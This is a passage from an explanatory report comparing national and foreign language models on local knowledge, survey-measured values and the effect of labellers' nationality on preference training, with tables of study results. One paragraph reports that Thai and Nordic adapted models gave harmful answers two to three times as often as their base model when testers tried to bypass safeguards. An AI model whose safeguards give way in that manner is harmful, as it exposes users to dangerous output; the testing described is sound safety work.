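The argument for building skills is stronger, because people learn to train models by training them. CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, compares Latin American researchers without a model of their own to people studying magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. Rivero (2026), in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, credits the project with giving hundreds of technologists practical training and building research networks in 15 countries. The project can provide these benefits without beating Gemma, but it needs continued funding. At the launch, Rivero put the project's initial funding at about $550,000, including $250,000 from a regional development bank.

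## Do national models know their country better and share its values?

National models often know more about their own country than foreign models of similar general ability, but the strongest foreign models usually know even more. There is little evidence that national models share the opinions of the people who live there.

Knowing a country and sharing its values need not go together. A model may know that many Indians find it rude to pass the salt with the left hand and still answer an opinion poll like an American. Researchers test knowledge with questions that have a right answer, and they test values by giving the model survey questions and comparing its answers with those of a national sample.

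### Citizenship tests and school exams

Chae and colleagues tested ten models, mostly from 2024, in six languages. They took 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language from material for naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

| Model (home country) | English | French | Chinese | Korean | Thai | Norwegian |
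|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (US) | 100 | 98.1 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 95.0 |
| Mistral-123B (France) | 99.0 | 95.2 | 67.9 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2-72B (China) | 99.0 | 90.5 | 85.3 | 55.9 | 63.9 | 74.3 |
| HyperCLOVA X (South Korea) | 85.0 | 90.5 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 46.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (US) | 97.0 | 81.9 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
| Typhoon 8B (Thailand) | 93.0 | 85.7 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 45.8 | 61.4 |
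| Nordic Llama 3 8B (Sweden) | 83.0 | 73.3 | 30.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 61.4 |

Alibaba's two Qwen2 models, with 72 and 7 billion weights, were the only national models that beat GPT-4o on questions from their own country. The scores imply that there were 109 Chinese questions, so each model led by four. The questions came from C-Eval, a public test on which Alibaba reports its own results. Both models scored the same in Chinese, but the smaller one did worse in every other language, which could mean that both had seen some of the Chinese questions in training.

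HyperCLOVA X finished 16 points behind GPT-4o in Korean, but it beat the French and Chinese models by more than 14 points. In English, both of those models beat it by 14 points. Since HyperCLOVA X is weaker than them in general, its lead in Korean probably comes at least partly from its Korean training text.

The two small adapted models show no such gain. Typhoon answered three fewer Thai questions correctly than Llama 3, the model it came from, and the Nordic model answered one fewer Norwegian question. The Nordic model also lost 14 points in English and fell to around guessing level in Korean and Thai. (Its Swedish developers aimed it at several Nordic languages, and Chae and colleagues did not test it in Swedish.)

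Fifteen native speakers also rated free-form answers from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4o scored higher for fit with local norms in Korean (4.8 to HyperCLOVA X's 4.3), Thai (4.0 to Typhoon's 3.0), Norwegian (5.0 to the Nordic model's 1.8) and Chinese (4.2 to 3.8 for Qwen2-72B, which had the better exam score). HyperCLOVA X scored higher than GPT-4o, 4.7 to 4.3, at continuing a passage from a Korean novel, but with so few raters that gap could come from one person giving one extra point.

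Local adaptation also seems to have weakened safety. When testers tried to bypass the models' safeguards, the Thai and Nordic models produced harmful answers two to three times as often as the Llama model they were based on. Fine-tuning can undo earlier safety training, so a developer who adapts a foreign model needs to test its safety again.

### Facts that are rare in English

Exam questions about kings and constitutions favour large foreign models because the answers are widely available online. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for facts that are harder to learn from English text. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions in 11 languages from local sources, including folklore sites, forums and an official French legal database. Each question has one short answer, which the model must produce without multiple-choice options. An audit found direct evidence in English for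 only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages.

The score, F, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions a model answers correctly and the percentage it answers correctly among those it attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.5 per cent of all questions correctly and 64.5 per cent of those it attempted, so its F is 2 × 39.5 × 64.5 / (39.5 + 64.5) = 49.0. A model can therefore score low because it often declines to answer.

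The study tested 21 models from American and Chinese companies. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Chinese | English | French | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (US) | 56.8 | 74.9 | 79.7 | 73.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 44.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 62.4 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | 43.9 | 62.1 | 67.8 | 56.4 | 51.0 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro-H (China) | 55.7 | 53.3 | 48.0 | 34.0 | 30.9 |
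| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 50.9 | 60.5 | 55.1 | 45.8 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus (China) | 34.9 | 47.7 | 53.2 | 31.7 | 39.3 |

Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, beat GPT-5.5 by 11 points in Chinese and lost to it by 28 in Korean. This repeats the HyperCLOVA X pattern with newer models and harder questions. But in Chinese, Gemini scored slightly higher than Doubao, and Qwen3.5-Plus, another Chinese model, scored well below GPT-5.5, so being Chinese was neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score.

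ByteDance also led the study, but the team's method of choosing questions probably worked against its own model, Doubao. The team tested draft questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, and reviewed any that these models answered correctly too often. This makes the final set harder for those three model families than for Gemini, which may explain part of Gemini's lead. Gemini also graded the answers. Human checkers agreed with 98 per cent of its grades, and with the same share of the grades it gave its own answers.

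None of the 21 models comes from a small country's national programme. The closest thing is a side experiment on the 84 French questions. CroissantLLM, a French-focused model with 1.7 billion weights, answered 11 correctly (13.1 per cent), while Alibaba's Qwen3 of the same size answered 3 (3.6 per cent). Two somewhat larger models from the French company Mistral answered 19.0 and 22.6 per cent correctly.

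Chen and colleagues call this "trend evidence" because the models also differ in design and training goals, and they warn against applying it to local models in general. This is the comparison most favourable to local training, yet a French user would still be far better off with Gemini than with any of these small models.

The team also tested two cheaper remedies for missing knowledge. In one trial, translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5, and giving the model web search results for the original question raised it to 25.9. In a separate comparison, search added 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.2 and a small Doubao model but made no difference for DeepSeek. General web search often doesn't find the local page, or the model doesn't use it. A search tool connected to a national archive might do better, but the team did not test one.

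### Knowing which country a question is about

People rarely name their own country when they ask a question. Someone in Lisbon who asks "In what year did the republican revolution take place?" expects the answer 1910, but a model could take it as a question about France. In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) built a test of 327 such questions about Portugal. Nine students wrote them under rules against naming Portugal, giving hints or asking things that only specialists would know.

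The team compared the Gervásio models, which are fine-tuned for Portuguese, with the Llama models they are based on. The team asked each question twice, the second time with an instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Question alone | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 |
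| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 |

Without the instruction, the large Gervásio model beat both Llama and Gemini. With it, Llama did slightly better than Gervásio, and Gemini led by a wide margin. Fine-tuning seems to have taught Gervásio to assume that the user is Portuguese, but to have added few facts about Portugal. On a more conventional test, where the questions name the country, the two 70B models scored 51.7 and 50.0.

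Branco and colleagues think the instruction artificially inflates the scores, since users do not normally supply it. That is reasonable if the aim is to see how a model behaves by default, but the right-hand column is a better measure of what the model knows. A Portuguese bank could write the instruction into its chatbot once, at almost no cost, so this particular benefit is a weak argument for training a model.

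The students were also told to prefer questions that ChatGPT and similar services get wrong. Without that rule, Gemini would probably have done better on its own.

### Indian models and the models they came from

The most detailed study of a single country is Indian. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six Indian models, with 7 to 24 billion weights, with six global ones. They took 46 questions about India and 20 about the United States from CulturalBench, a multiple-choice test of customs and everyday culture. Four of the Indian models have a known foreign parent, which allows a before-and-after comparison:

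| Starting model → Indian model | India, before | India, after | US, before | US, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57 | 45 | 69 | 59 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57 | 52 | 69 | 70 |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50 | 53 | 82 | 74 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81 | 79 | 92 | 87 |

Only Aryabhatta improved on the Indian questions, and only by three points. GPT-4o, which has no Indian training to speak of, scored 85.

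The study also used NormAd, a test in which models read a description of a scene and judge whether someone behaved acceptably. Given only the country's name, Mistral judged 61 per cent of the 29 Indian scenes correctly and Sarvam-M 35 per cent. Guessing would score 33 per cent. In one scene, a guest passes the salt with only her left hand. Mistral correctly judged this unacceptable in India, but Sarvam-M did not.

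Agarwal and colleagues mark all the changes on the Indian questions in the table as statistically significant, but this is misleading because there are only 46 questions. They asked each one 120 times, with the options in every possible order, which removes the effect of the order but does not make the sample of questions any larger. Sarvam-M's two-point loss amounts to about one question. The 26-point fall on etiquette amounts to seven or eight questions out of 29 and is harder to dismiss.

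The Indian models may not have lost knowledge, though. Their developers often started from a raw pretrained model, while the study compared the results with the version that the foreign company had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The team argues that such fine-tuning adds no facts. That is roughly true, but fine-tuning does help a model apply a norm to a scene and answer in the required format. The same problem made it hard to tell why Latam-GPT scored below Llama.

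All the models did better on the American questions than on the Indian ones. Nobody matched the two sets for difficulty, so the American questions may have been easier, and the result does not show that the models know the United States better.

### Why the studies of local knowledge disagree

Zhang and colleagues found that home-built models had an unusually large advantage in their own language, but Chae and Agarwal found national models losing to foreign ones. These findings are compatible because Zhang's team compared each model's score in the local language with its own score in English, while Chae and Agarwal compared the models with each other. HyperCLOVA X would do well on the first comparison because its Korean is strong for a model of its general ability, but it lost to GPT-4o on the second.

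The amount of local text also differs greatly. The Basque developers trained Llama 2 on billions of tokens of Basque, and the largest model gained 13 points on questions about Basque culture. By contrast, according to Agarwal, the makers of the Indian models Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction data into Indian languages and added little native text, such as 6,000 Hindi how-to articles.

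The Indian results are therefore little evidence of what a large body of native text would do. Agarwal's team thinks models need more native text, especially in pretraining, but did not test this. One of their six models is mild evidence against it. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have pretrained from scratch, scored 73 on the Indian questions, level with Llama 3.1 8B.

A country with very little text on the web has more to gain. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested models with material from Igbo sources in Nigeria, checked by native speakers. Most of the models lacked the cultural knowledge even when asked in English, and switching to Igbo mainly made their language worse. Filling in that knowledge would require text about Igbo life, in any language, because better Igbo grammar would not supply it. The paper also found that multiple-choice questions can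 make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, which is another reason to doubt high scores on the older tests.

### Do the models' opinions match public opinion at home?

Researchers usually compare countries' values using a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It is based on ten questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as God, abortion and trust in other people. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. India sits towards the traditional and survival ends.

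Agarwal's team put the ten questions to each model 100 times, using ten versions of the instructions. No model fell in India's part of the map. When the questions were in English and did not mention India, the United States' position on the map was closer to India's than that of any Indian model. Sarvam-M was the closest of the Indian models, but its parent model, Mistral, was closer. Telling the models to answer as an average person in India moved the global models about 20 per cent nearer to India and the Indian models only 6 per cent.

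Averages on a map hide a lot, so the team also used 94 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question they compared three sets of percentages: how Indians answered, how Americans answered, and how likely the model was to choose each option. Their measure of similarity is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no overlap. A model's lean on a question is

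lean = similarity(model, India) − similarity(model, US)

Positive numbers mean a lean towards India. But a given lean means more when the two countries nearly agree, because there is less room between them. The normalised score therefore divides by that room:

normalised lean = lean / (1 − similarity(India, US))

If the countries have a similarity of 0.6, a lean of 0.1 is 0.1/0.4, or 25 per cent of the possible range. If their similarity is 0.1, the same lean is 0.1/0.9, or 11 per cent. The score stays between −1 and +1 because the lean can't exceed the distance between the two countries. The team left out questions with a similarity above 0.6, where small differences would have produced extreme scores.

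All the global models that could be tested leaned towards American opinion. So did three of the six Indian models, Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda, while the other three scored near zero. None of the eleven models leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M's normalised lean was 22 per cent towards the United States, slightly more than Mistral's. Asking the questions in Hindi changed the Indian models' scores by only 0.06 on average.

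For example, when asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 53 per cent of the Indian sample called it somewhat or very good and 19 per cent gave no answer, while 63 per cent of the American sample said "very bad". Sarvam-M assigned a 98 per cent probability to "very bad". These rounded figures give it a normalised lean of about −0.7 on this question.

But a model that picked one of the five answers at random would score about +0.6, because the Indian answers are spread widely. A model gets a better score for being undecided wherever Indians are divided. Airavata and Gajendra, two of the models near zero, also did little better than guessing on the etiquette test, so their apparent neutrality could be noise.

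The lean also doesn't show whether a model has become more or less similar to both countries. Sarvam-M's average similarity to Indian opinion was 0.44, compared with 0.33 for its parent, Mistral. Its similarity to American opinion was also higher, at 0.55 compared with 0.43. Sarvam-M is therefore closer to Indian opinion than Mistral is, even though it leans slightly further towards the United States. Four of the six Indian models were closer to Indian opinion than Americans are, which is the reverse of the result on the map.

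It is also unclear whether a national model should match poll results. Agarwal's team cites researchers who distinguish between a model that presents the range of views, one that adopts a user's view on request, and one whose answers match the population's percentages. An Indian ministry might want a model that can explain why many Indians tell pollsters they like military rule, but not necessarily one that recommends military rule.

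### Can a survey measure a model's values?

A person's answers to a survey usually have some connection with what they say elsewhere. With a language model, the answer can change with the tone of the instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the same ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map to twelve models. They compared three sources of variation in a ratio:

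noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the spread in a model's answers when only the random numbers used to choose its words change, σ_prompt is the spread across 30 wordings of the instructions, and σ_culture is the spread between the average answers of the different models. If the ratio is above 1, a model's own answers vary more than models typically differ from each other.

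This happened in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, or 42 per cent. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about as far apart as some countries are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Nguyen and Ahmad had also tried a small change to the question about God to stop one model from refusing to answer, and that change alone made it the least reliable of the ten questions.

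Models from the same company can also be far apart. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion weights, were 4.8 units apart, and neither moved towards China. AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, had no position because it refused to answer the question on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad take these results as evidence that local training text doesn't pull a model towards local values. The evidence is weak because they asked everything in English, and AceGPT might have answered if asked in Arabic.

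The models still tilted Western. All ten that the team could place fell in the self-expressive half of the map, wherever they came from. The ratio doesn't count against this, because it measures whether the survey can distinguish between models. If twelve models all give nearly the same Western answer, σ_culture is tiny and the ratio is large, but the tilt is real as far as the survey can measure it. The noise does undermine rankings, such as the claim that Mistral is nearer to India than Sarvam-M is.

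Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in five larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. Either change often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data.

The answer options can even create an opinion. An earlier study made GPT-4o choose between saving people in one country and people in another, and concluded that the model valued human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, the model chose it every time. They also had models answer as people from various countries. Even with carefully tuned instructions, the models' answers differed more from real people's answers than answers from people in different countries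 differed from each other.

Agarwal's team guarded against some of this by averaging over every order of the options in the opinion test and over ten sets of instructions for the map. Averaging gives a stable number, but it doesn't show that the number predicts anything else the model does. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) adds a stricter check of how individual people's answers to different questions go together, for example whether the religious ones also reject abortion. A model could match India's average on both questions and still combine the answers in a way that few Indians do.

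Branco and colleagues object to surveys for a different reason. They argue that what people regard as their culture often has little to do with the attitudes surveys measure. For instance, Portuguese people of all levels of education like fado music. On this view, a model could place Portugal wrongly on every axis of the map and still be familiar with what Portuguese people regard as their culture.

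### What happens when Indians write with an Indian model

Since survey answers are so unstable, it helps to look at ordinary use. Agarwal's team asked 115 Indians to write short texts about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote alone, while the others got suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed.

Texts written with Sarvam-M were only slightly closer than those written with GPT-4o to what people wrote alone. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.559 with GPT-4o, a statistically significant difference. For food and public figures, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, and included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It did better with festivals, typically suggesting Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose India's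 Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, which is an American Independence Day custom.

When the team told Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian user, all its first suggestions became Indian, much as the Portuguese instruction had brought out knowledge that Llama already had. But the style hardly changed, and the model still wrote about "spices that tell a story" and festivals full of light and laughter, as a travel brochure for foreigners might.

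The team blames a shortage of text by Indians about their own lives. That may be right, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effects of the example answers and preference labels, which also shape how a model writes. Raters in any country may well reward prose that reads like a brochure.

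## Does it matter which country the labellers come from?

Suppose 70 per cent of labellers in country A prefer answer X to answer Y, but only 30 per cent in country B do. If 90 per cent of the labelling pool comes from A, the pool prefers X 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30). The reward model that best fits these preferences scores X higher than Y by ln(66/34). If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty weight β is 0.1, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of X by (66/34)^10, or about 760. The model then gives X about 99.9 per cent of the time in both countries, although most labellers in B prefer Y.

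This calculation assumes that X and Y are the only possible answers, that the labellers are typical of their countries, that the reward model reproduces the pool's choices exactly and that training reaches its optimum. It also assumes that nothing in a question indicates where the user lives. If people in A and B write in different languages, a reward model can learn to score the same answer differently in each, and the trained model may still give B's preferred answer in B's language.

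Under the same assumptions, the result is most sensitive to the make-up of the pool when the two countries supply similar numbers of labellers:

| Labellers from A | Pool's preference for X | Lead of X | Model gives X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 0.66 | 99.9% |
| 60% | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 46% | −0.16 | 17% |
| 10% | 34% | −0.66 | 0.1% |

A company that cut country A's share of the labelling from 60 to 40 per cent would reverse the model's usual answer. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much labellers' preferences differ between real countries.

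### How much do preferences differ between countries?

Even with the large gap in this example, people within each country often disagree. Two people from the same country would disagree 42 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for two people from different countries. If the two countries are the same size, country explains 16 per cent of the variance in people's choices.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected preferences from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, they held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The instructions steered two thirds of the conversations towards personal values or controversies, where people were most likely to disagree.

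The ranking of the models depended on where the participants came from. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa.

Part of this is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the order of the top ten models changed a lot from one sample to the next. They aimed for at least 300 participants each in the United States and Britain, which left about 900 for the rest of the world. If models have similar scores, a small difference in score can also move one down seven places, so a change in rank is a poor measure of the size of the disagreement.

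*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more representative survey, run for Meta. It asked 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) to choose between answers to everyday requests, such as how to get over stage fright. Each person saw 20 of 60 requests, with four answers to each. Three reflected different values, for example a traditional one, a secular one and a balanced one. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3.

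The team used the answers people chose to place them on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. People within each country varied widely, but the five countries looked much alike, and the axes did not explain differences between them. The same axes clearly separate countries in surveys about God and abortion. So a labeller's country may matter little for advice on stage fright but a lot for advice on abortion.

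The spread within countries may be partly noise as well. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned these two axes, and the main analysis left out every case where someone picked the default answer. An American's position on each axis therefore rested on about three choices, so people with identical values would still have ended up at different positions.

The default answers show a clearer national difference. Americans picked them 61 per cent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. With 3,000 people in each country, chance cannot explain a gap that wide. Translation might explain some of it, since the Americans and half of the Indians read the answers as Llama wrote them, while everyone else read translations. If each country contributed the same number of choices, country explains about 3 per cent of the variance in whether someone picked the default.

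That share is small, but it could still matter where it moves a country's preference across 50 per cent, as in the worked example.

### Country compared with other traits

Labellers from the right country may not represent its population. Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups of Americans picking their favourite model for everybody. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the whole population less well than those picked by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people picked models that suited the whole population at least as well as the representative groups' picks, but left non-white Americans worse off.

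No choice of group could have pleased everyone. Participants in the American sample chose even the most popular model over three others only 45 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from picking at random.

Individual traits are often poor predictors too. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) examined when language models agree with human labellers about contentious texts. The best predictor by far was how divided people were about the text. The labeller's gender, race and education mattered much less, and the analysis did not include country. A developer who wants to know where labels will be unreliable may therefore learn more from asking ten people the same question than from recording their demographics.

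### Labellers can only choose between the answers they see

Local labellers cannot express a preference for an answer that no model writes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the labels record only which secular reply people liked best.

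All 21 models the team tested leaned towards secular and self-expressive values when answering the everyday requests in English. Developers usually get the candidate answers that labellers compare by having models answer the same question several times. Averaged across models, a set of four such answers included at least one traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time, and at least one that stressed security and survival 30 per cent of the time. When the team asked for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

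To test whether this affects training, the team had GPT-4o pick the answers closest to one set of values, such as traditional ones, and trained Llama models on its choices. With the original PRISM answers, the trained models beat their starting versions on the chosen values barely more often than chance. With the deliberately varied answers, they won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

GPT-4o both labelled the answers and judged the results, so the experiment does not show how well training captures what Brazilians want. But it strongly suggests that a country could pay for thousands of local labels and change the model very little if the labellers saw only near-identical answers. Meta's team used varied answers for its public data set, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 labellers in the same five countries.

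### Do local labels improve a model?

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) tested this with 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Two native speakers of Chinese, two of Arabic and five of Japanese rated nine models' answers from 1 to 10. The team paired the best and worst answers to each question and trained four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on these pairs, mostly using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO has the same objective as RLHF but adjusts the language model directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model.

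GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to 150 new questions per culture with human reference answers and scored them, also from 1 to 10. The table gives the Chinese results. HelpSteer3 contains general preferences from human labellers. UltraFeedback, used here in translation, contains general preferences that GPT-4 supplied in English.

| Model | Before | After HelpSteer3 | After UltraFeedback | After CARE |
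|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 | 6.13 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 | 7.00 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 | 3.28 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 | 3.69 | 3.31 | 3.61 |

CARE gave the best result for three of the four models, with far fewer pairs than the full general collections. Its advantage was smaller in Arabic. Gemma rose from 5.33 to 5.77 with the translated UltraFeedback and to 5.85 with CARE, while Llama reached 3.88 with the translated UltraFeedback and 3.87 with CARE. For these two models, translated labels from an American AI system produced most or all of the gain that labels from native speakers did.

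The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the labellers' nationality, because CARE also differs from the general data in subject matter. One of the team's experiments suggests that subject matter has an effect of its own. When they trained Llama only on pairs about foreign cultures, its score on local culture fell, even though the same group of native speakers had rated the pairs. An equal mixture of local and foreign subjects worked best.

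The native speakers may also have contributed knowledge more than taste. When other native speakers rated a sample of the same answers, they agreed closely with the first group, as people do when they recognise a right answer. A foreigner who had lived in Japan for years might have given many of the same labels. To separate knowledge from taste, researchers could have people from several countries label answers to questions that have no right answer, then train one model on each country's labels.

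Labels had less effect than local text. Guo and colleagues also tested Swallow, a family of foreign models that developers had further pretrained on Japanese text and then fine-tuned in Japanese. The table gives the scores on Japanese culture.

| Starting model | Original | CARE only | Swallow | Swallow and CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
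| Mistral 7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

Swallow's training raised the scores by 1.1 to 3.1 points, while the native labels added at most half a point. This fits with labels being a weak way to add knowledge, but the comparison is uneven because the Japanese labels covered only 757 training questions. A project that can afford either more text or a few hundred labelled questions would still do better to start with the text.

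### Separate reward models for seven countries

CARE concerns cultural questions, many of which have a right answer. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses the more open-ended PRISM conversations to train a separate reward model for each of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Each model started as an existing "global" reward model and was trained further on that country's labels.

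Their method first discards most of the pairs on which the global model already agrees with the country's labellers. It then gives each remaining pair a weight

W = min(1, e^((r_chosen − r_rejected) / T))

Here r is the global model's score, and T controls how sharply the weight falls. With T = 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.37 if the global model scores the rejected answer one point higher than the chosen one, and 0.05 if the gap is three points. The idea is that mild disagreement reflects a real cultural difference, while strong disagreement is more likely to be an error or an extreme view.

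The table shows how often the reward models predicted the choices of new participants from the same country, averaged over the seven countries. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Training | OpenAssistant (small) | Tülu 3 (8 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, no further training | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| All of the country's labels | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| Weighting only | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7 | 61.4 |
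| Filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4 | 61.8 |

National labels clearly helped the small model, but they added at most half a point to Tülu 3. Tülu 3 without national labels did better than the small model trained on all of them. So a developer might gain as much from a better general reward model as from labellers in Chile.

Even the small model's gain may have little to do with nationality. The global models had not been trained on PRISM, so labels from any country might have helped them predict PRISM ratings. None of the comparisons trained a model on labels from one country, such as Canada, and tested it on ratings from another, such as Chile.

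The test groups were also tiny. Oh and colleagues included countries with just over 20 participants and reserved 15 per cent of the people for testing, so a country with 40 participants would have had six in the test. The Mexican results look erratic for this reason. The small model scored 60.9 per cent there when trained on all the labels and 67.7 per cent with filtering and weighting, but only 63.4 per cent with the tuned settings.

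On a separate set of international survey questions, the method raised average similarity to national opinion from 83.0 to 89.7 per cent. This average covers Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, which the team chose partly because the method had already done well there. Australia's score fell slightly. All the training data were in English, including the Mexican and Chilean conversations.

A drawback of the weighting is that labels count least when people in a country firmly reject what the global model scores highest. In the worked example, country B could have little or no influence on the questions where it differs most from A. Oh and colleagues present the weighting as a safeguard against extreme views, which it may be, but a global model's score cannot distinguish an extreme view from an unusual national consensus.

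### Did preference training make models more American?

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine open models from different stages of training, using 245 survey questions with answers from seven countries. The finished chat models had moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia. Llama 2 started 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, and its chat version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion.

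Of the four chat models in the study, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preference labels. The other three learned from labels produced by GPT-4, which makes it harder to attribute the results to American labellers. GPT-4's labels may reflect the preferences of the people who labelled its own answers, or the slant of its training text.

Example answers may have mattered more than preference labels. In another test, models read transcripts of a word-guessing game played in English and had to name the secret word. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. The preference training that followed had a much smaller effect.

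A reward model's bias also doesn't always reach the language model. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model behind a chatbot called Starling to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched that of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). But after training with this reward model, Starling still ranked countries roughly as its base model did. This is probably because few such questions came up in training, so the reward model had little effect on the answers.

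Later work supports the finding of a Western tilt but gives less evidence about its cause. The 21 models in Meta's study all leaned the same way in English, but some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' content moderation judgements with those of labellers from different groups. In model profiles built from three outside data sets, the models were least like men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most like women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

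When the profiles were built from the same data set as the labellers' own judgements, the group each model most resembled varied. A small Llama was closest to men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural sphere, and a small Qwen was closest to young Arab men. Because the results depend so much on the data set, they are weak evidence that models favour any one group. A resemblance also would not show that labellers caused it.

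### Did "delve" come from African labellers?

Since ChatGPT appeared, "delve" and some other words have become far more common in scientific abstracts. Willison's *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* summarises an explanation proposed by the journalist Alex Hern. AI companies outsource labelling to countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary. If labellers there prefer answers that sound like good formal English to them, the models would learn to use words like "delve".

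There is good evidence that something after pretraining causes the overuse. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue almost 10,000 medical abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the version with instruction and preference training used it 51.4 times. The second version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and it used 813 of those more than the people who wrote the abstracts had. But it had learnt from example answers as well as preference labels, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them was responsible.

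Juzek and Ward then tested whether labellers like such words. They recruited 400 people, 90 per cent from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and showed them pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. After removing careless participants, they had 213 left, who chose the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4 per cent of the time.

Training could make even this slight preference noticeable in the model's answers. A 52.4 per cent majority gives a lead of 0.096, and with β = 0.1 training would raise the wordier abstract's share of the answers from 50 to 72 per cent. So the experiment makes it plausible that preference labels contribute to the overuse.

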